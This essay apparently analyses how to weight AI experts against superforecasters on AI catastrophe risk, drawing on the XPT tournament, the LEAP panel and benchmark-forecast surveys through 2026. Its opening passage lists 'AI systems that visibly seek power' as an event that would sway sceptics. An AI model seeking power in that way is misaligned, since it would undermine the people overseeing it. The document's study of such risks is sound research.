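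A second measure, calculated separately for each person, compares how informative a question is with how informative it would be to learn whether AI causes the catastrophe. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative. For a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%, an example would be a question about an event with a 20% chance of happening that would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The most informative questions for one group were seldom the most informative for the other. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in aligning AI systems with human intentions, and sceptics from lethal new technologies and AI systems that visibly seek power. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

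In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which reasonably likely events would most change their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters gave each event a probability and said how their own extinction estimate would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

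Even after a ninefold improvement, the questions provided little information. The best platform question provided 0.28% of the information that the superforecasters would get from knowing whether extinction happens. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing deaths on a large scale by 2050 with an ineffective response, provided 6.3%. The best one for 2030 provided 3.6%, and it covers events such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. Governments are unlikely to want to wait for either kind of event before deciding whose estimates to trust. The ratings also came from only eight people, all relatively sceptical and working quickly, so they indicate what might persuade sceptics. The interviewed experts tended to learn more from questions about whether AI systems are aligned.

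### Where the worldviews differ

The two sides in the 2023 project agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, counting only cognitive work. The concerned group's median was 88%. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The arithmetic mean of these two estimates is 35% with equal weights, and giving either group three times the weight of the other moves it by only 2.5 points.

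Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long delay between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that runs the world, partly because they thought physical abilities would matter and many tasks would still need humans.

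Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI in particular. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected the less intelligent species to fare badly again. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Both starting points have some historical support, and the groups disagree about which precedent applies to AI.

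A record of good short-run forecasts does not settle which worldview is right about 2100. Suppose an analyst gives each worldview the same credence, then sees how a set of short-run questions resolved. The odds between the worldviews should change by the ratio of the probabilities of those outcomes under each worldview. If those probabilities were similar, the ratio is close to 1 and the analyst learns almost nothing about 2100, however good the Brier scores. This was a problem in the XPT. Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute say that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved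 by mid-2025.

The best defense of the superforecasters is that choosing a sensible starting point is itself a forecasting skill, and that assuming slow change has served them well on most subjects. This deserves some weight. But the concerned group's whole argument is that AI will be an exception, and both sides would have predicted the superforecasters' success on questions where nothing exceptional happened.

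Forecasting records don't divide the two camps cleanly either. Several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run questions, and two of the sceptics took part as domain experts. An analyst who kept only the people with proven forecasting skill would still have both worldviews on the panel.

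## What the first resolved tournament questions showed

The XPT's organizers included short-run questions partly to find out whether the best short-run forecasters shared a view of long-run risk, which would have given analysts a reason to give that view extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute counts 172 questions in all, apparently by treating each date or part of the tournament's 59 questions as a separate question.

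Some answers were in dollars per kilogram and others in tonnes or percentages, so the institute could not simply average the errors. It instead reports accuracy in standard deviations, which express the difference between two scores relative to their usual spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, a person one standard deviation above the median does better than 84% of people. The institute compared superforecasters with specialists answering questions in their own field, so an AI researcher's forecast of hydrogen prices does not count against the specialists. It also compared the participants with educated members of the public, two mechanical rules and the participants' pooled forecasts.

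| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants over the least accurate | 0.18 standard deviations, not significant |
| Median participant over the educated public | 1.82 standard deviations |
| Median of all forecasts over individual participants | About 1 standard deviation |
| Individual participants over a no-change rule or a trend rule | No advantage |

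A gap of 0.18 standard deviations is like the difference between the 50th and the 57th percentile. The sample was too small to show that the groups were exactly equal. With 89 people in one group and 80 in the other, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.15, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from a small lead for the group that trailed to a lead of nearly half a standard deviation for the group that was ahead. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the experts dropped out and other people might have done better on a different set of 38 questions.

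Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. On these questions, pooling forecasts mattered much more than choosing whose to pool. But pooling could not remove errors that participants shared. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

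Individual participants did no better than a rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend. There is weak evidence that the pooled median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so caution could improve a forecaster's score as much as skill could.

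### Where the specialists did better

The two groups differed much more on AI. Three of the questions were about scores on tests for language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. A fourth question was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

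| Question | Superforecasters' probability for the outcome | Experts' probability for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three tests, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on this measure over many questions, because results would be higher than expected as often as lower. Both groups therefore underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

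This gap is consistent with equal accuracy overall because the four questions are only about a tenth of the 38. If the specialists had beaten the superforecasters by one standard deviation on each of the four, an average deficit of 0.12 standard deviations on the other 34 would have cancelled their lead.

Climate technology probably accounts for some of that deficit. The experts' forecast for the price of hydrogen was off by $4 and the superforecasters' by $3. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.60 million among the experts and 0.32 million among the superforecasters. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. So the specialists' lead on AI may partly reflect a general optimism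 about their own subject that happened to be right about AI.

The Olympiad question also has a selection problem. It asked for a year, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. If AI hadn't won by then, the question would still be open and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their doubts. The gap between the groups doesn't depend on this question, since the averages without it are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. But scoring "when" questions as they resolve tends to favour people who expect things to happen soon.

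Superforecasters had already underestimated progress on two of these tests. In a 2021 contest described on the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Specialists did not always do better. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had expected even slower progress on MATH. A year later, Steinhardt's forecasts for the two tests were quite good, with the results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecast ranges. Specialists may have learned more from the 2022 results than superforecasters did, but one professor's forecasts are weak evidence for that.

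### Four benchmarks with one driver

A model that improves at mathematics usually improves at other subjects too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses a separate survey, notes that scores on five other benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. Anyone who underestimated that capability in 2022 would have been too low on all four XPT questions, and the scoring would have counted one mistake four times.

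The number of effective seeds cannot exceed 3.684 divided by the lowest correlation between any two of a forecaster's surprises, which limits what more benchmarks could add. If that correlation is 0.6, any number of AI benchmarks carries less information than about six independent questions, well short of the 15 or 20 seeds that users of the classical model recommend. This cap is too loose to help with only four questions, but the formula for the average of correlated errors applies directly. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.6 + 0.4/4, or 0.70. The four benchmarks are equivalent to the inverse of that variance, or about 1.4 independent questions.

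That is too few independent questions to identify the better forecasters in a group. A forecaster whose errors are typically twice as large as another's would still rank ahead about a quarter of the time, compared with 10% of the time on four independent questions.

Correlation among the four questions also weakens the comparison between the groups. If the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have only a 0.1% chance of averaging as low as the superforecasters' 9.7%, and a 4% chance of averaging as low as the experts' 24.6%. If they were effectively one question, those chances would be 9.7% and 24.6%, so either result could plausibly be bad luck. The actual chances lie somewhere between these two cases.

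The probabilities can also serve as evidence for one group's view of AI over the other's. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the questions are independent, multiplying these ratios gives odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If the questions all repeat one piece of evidence, a fair summary is the geometric mean, 2.8 to 1. Those lower odds still favour the experts' view of how fast AI is advancing, but they wouldn't justify ignoring the superforecasters.

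### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The most important result for weighting is that short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and each estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An analyst who kept only the most accurate quarter of participants would therefore have no clear reason to expect a higher or lower risk estimate.

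The sample size limits which correlations this result can rule out. For the 117 people who answered the question on extinction from AI, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% range of about −0.18 to 0.18. For the 29 AI experts alone, the range is about −0.37 to 0.37.

Even a correlation of 0.18 would matter on a panel this divided. If one standard deviation in the participants' risk estimates is a factor of ten, the typical estimate in the most accurate quarter would be 1.7 times that of the whole panel. Luck in the short-run scores also makes any real correlation look weaker. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.18.

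The participants' skill varied less than the general population's, because all of them were either superforecasters or specialists the organizers had screened. This narrow range lowers correlations. A correlation of 0.1 would rise to about 0.2 in a population with twice the spread of skill. But an analyst choosing weights within an expert panel faces the same narrow range, so the lower figure applies.

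A more serious limitation is that only four of the 38 questions were about AI. Suppose that scores on those four correlate at 0.6 with one another, while scores on the other 34 are independent and unrelated to views on AI risk. The AI questions would then account for about a quarter of the variance in total scores. If accuracy on the AI questions had a correlation of 0.3 with estimates of AI risk, total accuracy would have a correlation of only 0.15, which a sample of this size could not distinguish from zero.

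Scoring people on the AI questions alone would not solve the problem. The experts gave higher probabilities both to fast progress and to extinction, so the correlation between accuracy on AI and estimated risk would probably be positive across all participants. But that correlation would mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. An analyst would need the correlation within each group to judge whether accuracy goes with a particular view of the risk, and 29 experts and four overlapping questions are too few to estimate it reliably.

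The survey that Epoch AI analysed is more focused on AI. In it, 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI, predicted scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Some expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and others expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39), with a small advantage for those who expected them later. This is evidence about beliefs on timing rather than danger, and three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines. Still, a year of benchmark results did little to show which group was right about timing, even though the questions were chosen for their relevance to AI.

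### From AI's speed to its danger

The experts' lead on AI benchmarks might still be a reason to trust them more on extinction. The argument for a high risk this century assumes, among other things, that AI will advance quickly, and the superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they expected advanced AI to come late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters again underestimated the speed of progress on newer questions, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field in which techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. If the assumption of slow change keeps proving wrong for AI's abilities, it becomes a weaker reason to dismiss an AI disaster.

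But an estimate of danger also depends on premises that benchmark scores do not test, such as whether developers can control very capable systems and whether governments would react in time. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance that AI advances slowly and causes no catastrophe this century, a 36% chance that it advances quickly and safely, and a 4% chance that it advances quickly and causes one. If the benchmark results favour fast progress by 2.8 to 1, the risk of catastrophe rises from 4% to 6.5%. At 65 to 1, it rises to 9.8%. Evidence about speed alone could not raise it above 10%, because that is the chance of catastrophe the analyst assigns if progress is fast.

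The survey after the XPT allows a similar calculation with the participants' own answers. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median extinction estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. An analyst who now takes AGI by 2070 for granted can use the higher figures, which have an equally weighted mean of 3.5%, compared with 1.1% for the original ones. Keeping the original figures and giving the AI experts three times the superforecasters' weight yields only 1.6%. So correcting the assumption about timing changes the result much more than reweighting the people does. It also avoids treating success on MATH and MMLU as evidence of good judgment about extinction. (The calculation is rough, since four benchmarks do not make AGI by 2070 certain and medians need not combine in this way.)

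Evidence from other AI questions gives more reason for caution. The respondents in Epoch AI's analysis predicted some benchmark results almost exactly. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

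An earlier analysis by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, they showed no clear bias in either direction. Forecasters who underestimate AI on some questions may therefore not do so on others, even a year or two ahead. The result does not show that AI's effects lag behind its test scores, because some of these measures had little to do with AI's abilities.

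People who expect danger have also made errors about the speed of AI progress, but they overestimated it. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI soon automates its own research and then becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, checked its measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. That was closer than most forecasts came, and Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate. But its success so far is in predicting how quickly AI improves, and someone who expected equally fast progress and a safe outcome would have scored the same.

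### What the 2030 answers could add

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, about eight years after the participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1. If not, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely. The question also depends on one person's judgment, which makes it a fragile basis for weights.

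Other questions cover labor force participation in rich countries, spending on computer research, and the software and information services share of the US economy. These are closer to AI's effects on society than test scores are, so they could be better evidence about the dispute over risk. But a single AI boom would move several of them at once, so they would again count as fewer independent questions than they appear to be.

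The question about training costs could test whether the debate improved the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that this was far too low and that a run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's full report added that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after the debate. If the cost turns out to be far above both groups' forecasts, the debate will have made the experts less accurate. Analysts would then have a reason to record and weight forecasts made before a debate as well as after it.

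The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test whether the people who were accurate over the first three years remain accurate over five to eight, and whether the best forecasters over that longer period have distinctive views on existential risk. If skill does not persist over eight years, there is little reason to expect it to persist over the 78 years to 2100. Evidence that it does persist would strengthen the case for using track records, though eight years is still far short of 78.

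The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will probably add almost no evidence about whom to weight. Both groups' median forecasts were so low that if AI causes no catastrophe by then, the odds between their views will shift towards the superforecasters by only about a third of one percent.

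## The panel of AI experts and superforecasters, 2025 to 2026

Four resolved questions about AI were too few to rank the XPT's participants. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer new questions about AI every month for at least three years. Some questions resolve within months, so the institute hopes to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about the longer run. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three rounds, or waves.

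The panel has 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. The institute wanted experts policymakers were likely to consult, and it drew up lists in four fields. Computer scientists qualified through citations or top-rated conference papers. Economists qualified mainly through work on AI and technology or a place on a panel of leading economists. Industry professionals had contributed to leading AI models or worked at well-funded AI companies. Policy experts came from institutions that lead the debate on AI.

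The lists included about 4,000 people, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one survey. This share ranged from 3.5% in industry to 11% in policy. The panel's other experts presumably joined in other ways, such as on a colleague's recommendation.

Because so few people on the lists joined the panel, it could easily differ from the lists as a whole. Murphy and colleagues therefore give more weight to experts whose observable characteristics are scarce among the respondents, regardless of skill. This weighting did not change the main results. It cannot correct for traits that the lists don't record, such as how worried someone is about AI.

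The median superforecaster also spent more time on each survey, at 90 minutes, than the median expert, at 44, or the median member of the public, at 29. The institute ties part of the pay to accuracy. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate than experts, the extra time could be one reason.

### Disagreement between people and doubt within them

For most quantities, each panelist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues use these to estimate a full distribution for each expert, then combine the distributions into one. The spread of the combined distribution reflects both the experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the disagreement between them.

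Suppose one expert expects an AI system to score 40% on a test and another expects 60%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of their variances is 100. Their central estimates each lie 10 points from the mean, which adds another 100. The pooled forecast therefore has a variance of 200, half from each expert's own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

The real panel is close to this example. Uncertainty within individual experts' forecasts accounts for 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for 51%. This limits how much an analyst could gain by choosing the right people. Even if the analyst knew which expert to trust and used only that expert's forecast, 49% of the variance would remain, assuming that expert was as unsure as the average one. The standard deviation would fall by only 30%.

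Most of the disagreement is also within professions. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences between these groups were rarely statistically significant. Yet when the institute asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. These are seven famous mathematical problems, one of which mathematicians had already solved. An analyst could change the panel's median a great deal by choosing different individuals, but hardly at all by giving one field three times the weight of another.

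### How the two groups moved

In the 2025 waves, experts and superforecasters already agreed on most questions. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives a typical example from the fourth wave, in November and December. Experts expected the world's largest data centers to reach a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, and superforecasters expected 86, a difference that was not statistically significant.

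By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had revised their forecasts more than experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May and repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which has ten points and was devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

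| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.50 | 7.86 | 7.18 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 7.89 | 8.06 | 7.25 |
| Year AI reliably completes eight-hour software tasks | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks AI reliably completes by end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |

The first two rows compare the same people at both dates. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 and experts by 0.20, so the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In about nine months, the superforecasters' average had reached the experts' starting level. But 74% of all those who answered twice stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

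The last two rows use METR's measure of the longest software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time human experts need to finish it. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both groups had expected only slightly more than that by the end of December.

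The superforecasters' median date for AGI was also earlier, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. For this question, AGI meant a system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist in each group considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median date would be roughly the late 2050s. The question also depends on when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction over another question about what panelists would say.

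On questions like these, it now makes little difference which group gets more weight. Giving superforecasters three times the weight of experts, or the reverse, moves the average of the two groups' AGI dates by a year and a half, while the median expert's own middle range spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065.

Agreement between the groups does not make their shared answer reliable. Both groups follow the same news, and the institute publishes its results, so panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. If the errors of two equally accurate groups correlate at 0.9, averaging the groups removes only 5% of the error variance. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. As one reader pointed out, this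 was five problems out of 15, so the exact figure partly reflects luck. But no weighting of two groups that both expected slow progress could have produced an accurate forecast.

It is also unclear why superforecasters moved further. They may be quicker to change their minds when the evidence changes, the trait that made them accurate in the geopolitical tournaments, or their earlier forecasts may have needed more correction. Nine months of new AI systems visibly changed their forecasts on this question, while four months of argument in the XPT had hardly changed anyone's estimates of extinction.

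### Agreement about impact and disagreement about catastrophe

Wave 9 of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the dangers of AI again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. So superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group about serious accidents and attacks. We can infer little about extinction from these forecasts, since someone can expect a deadly power grid failure and still think that humanity would easily survive AI.

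Panelists also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The medians below come from the experts.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
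|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 30 AI experts in the XPT gave a median of 12% for nearly the same event by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The LEAP experts gave a lower figure even when they assumed rapid progress. One plausible reason is that the XPT's specialists had agreed to spend months on a tournament about existential risk, while the institute chose LEAP's experts for their prominence and included economists and policy specialists. Anyone who decides to "weight the experts" therefore still has to choose which experts, and that choice may matter as much as how much weight they get relative to superforecasters.

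The two columns also show how much a disagreement about the speed of AI progress can change the estimate. An analyst who gives the rapid scenario 30% and the slow one 70% gets a 4.4% risk by 2100. Reversing those probabilities gives 7.6%, about 1.7 times as much. (This ignores intermediate scenarios and treats the medians as one person's answers.) In the XPT, the AI experts' catastrophe estimate was nearly six times the superforecasters', so a disagreement about speed of this size could not have produced that gap alone. Some of the remaining disagreement is about how society would respond. In their written explanations, some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

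The institute's post gives these catastrophe medians for experts only. The evidence that superforecasters have caught up with experts comes from questions about AI's impact, timing and smaller harms, so an analyst cannot assume that the gap between the two groups on extinction has also closed.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored by one of the forecasters

If the two groups now agree because superforecasters had been too cautious, the superforecasters' earlier forecasts should have been less accurate than the AI experts'. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, checked a range of forecasts in October 2026 and ranked company leaders as the most accurate, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public last. The table combines the main examples with the LEAP experts' medians.

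| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026. Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026. Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
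| AI solves a major open mathematical problem | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

(Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33%, perhaps because the test's problems change over time. Both are far above the forecasts.)

The mathematics forecast was the worst miss. More than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey in December 2024, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had been one of the few people to predict such a result. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

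This example does not fit Todd's ranking very well, because the people who missed by decades were specialists. The LEAP results also make the ranking less secure, because if experts and superforecasters gave statistically similar answers to most questions, neither group can have been much more accurate than the other on those questions.

Todd chose the questions and is also one of the forecasters being scored. The choice did not flatter Todd, who admits that two of five formal forecasts fell outside their stated ranges, both much too slow. A bigger problem is that the groups did not all answer the same questions at the same time, so there is no common score. The examples were also easier to notice because AI had just done something remarkable. By October, a forecast for the end of December can be proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading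 AI companies by the end of 2026, for example, might still turn out to be an overestimate.

Some forecasts of modest change were correct. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd finds none. The company leaders' advantage also has limits. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. They also have a commercial interest in high expectations. In 2025, most LEAP experts rejected their best-known prediction, that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

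Todd forecast too little progress for two reasons. The first was doubt that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which led to forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. After a rise from 2% to 4%, three more steps bring the score to 10% if each adds two points, but to 32% if each doubles it. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since. Weights based on forecasts from early 2025 would therefore penalize some people for errors they no longer make.

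### A survey that mostly got 2025 right

The 421 people whose 2025 forecasts Epoch AI analysed did much better at forecasting benchmark results. Most came through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public. Most were fairly new to the field, and they were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

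| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Their forecasts for FrontierMath can be compared with LEAP's, which covered the same test. Around the start of 2025, these respondents expected a score of about 40% by the end of that year. Several months later, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. At least on this test, the enthusiasts forecast better than the panel of eminent specialists and proven forecasters.

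But the near-perfect median was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 25% when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Combining the two sets brought the overall median close to the result.

Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the answer, with an average of about 81%. That is very good calibration, though five related outcomes are a small test. Only 58% of the ranges for leading AI companies' revenue contained the answer.

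Epoch AI traces part of the revenue error to the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so the correct figure would have raised the high end of their forecasts to only about $19 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, 4.8 times the correct starting figure. An outdated starting figure pulls every forecast in the same direction, so an analyst has to correct the question rather than reweight the respondents.

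Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third out of 421 on the leaderboard, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. Both combine a forecasting background with good knowledge of the subject, the combination that also did best in the earlier comparison on infectious diseases. Their high rankings therefore do not settle the dispute between specialists and generalists either.

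### Whether AI defeats good forecasting methods

Alexander looks for the cause of the repeated underestimates in forecasting methods as well as in the forecasters. By late 2026, specialized AI systems matched or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events, but both had underestimated AI year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. If software and people make the same mistake, the cause is less likely to be stubbornness or fear of looking foolish and more likely to be a shared approach. However, the software learned from what people wrote, so it could have picked up their assumptions.

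Some experts told Alexander that there is no problem to explain, and simple arithmetic gives this view some support. If a single underlying rate of progress drives all AI results in a given year, and a forecaster is as likely to overestimate that rate as underestimate it, then the forecaster will be too low on nearly everything in half of all years, and in four consecutive years about 6% of the time. Anyone who watches 16 unrelated fields should expect to find one with such a run. People talk about AI partly because the run occurred there.

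The size of the misses is harder to dismiss. In the XPT, superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and four years later the forecast for the Millennium Prize Problem was 5%. If each set of results reflects one surprise and the two surprises are independent, a calibrated forecaster would see two such unlikely outcomes about once in 200 tries. This calculation overstates the case, because people remember both forecasts for having failed. The evidence still suggests that superforecasters tend to underestimate AI's abilities. However, respondents in the AI Digest survey did well on most benchmarks a year ahead, so the misses do not show that AI is unpredictable.

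LEAP can provide a better test because it will keep repeating old questions. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should not keep going in the same direction. The superforecasters' rise of 0.39 is a single revision and could be a sensible response to surprising news. Several more rises of that size would suggest that their method is wrong for AI.

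Some critics would give superforecasters' views on AI almost no weight. They argue that it makes sense to adopt someone's conclusion without checking it if that person has a good record on the same subject, comes from a field that reliably weeds out people who are wrong, or keeps producing arguments that hold up. Superforecasters earned their title mostly by forecasting geopolitics, and their record on AI benchmarks is poor. Some critics who have discussed AI with them also found that the superforecasters knew little about the technical arguments. The critics think AI is less like an election than like chess, where people would trust a grandmaster over a superforecaster to choose a move.

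A question about catastrophe is much broader than a question about a test score. It involves regulation, the spread of AI through the economy and the decisions of rival governments, and no group has a proven record on all of these. The benchmark results are a good reason to give superforecasters less weight on questions about AI's abilities, but nobody has measured how much those results should reduce their weight on questions about catastrophe.

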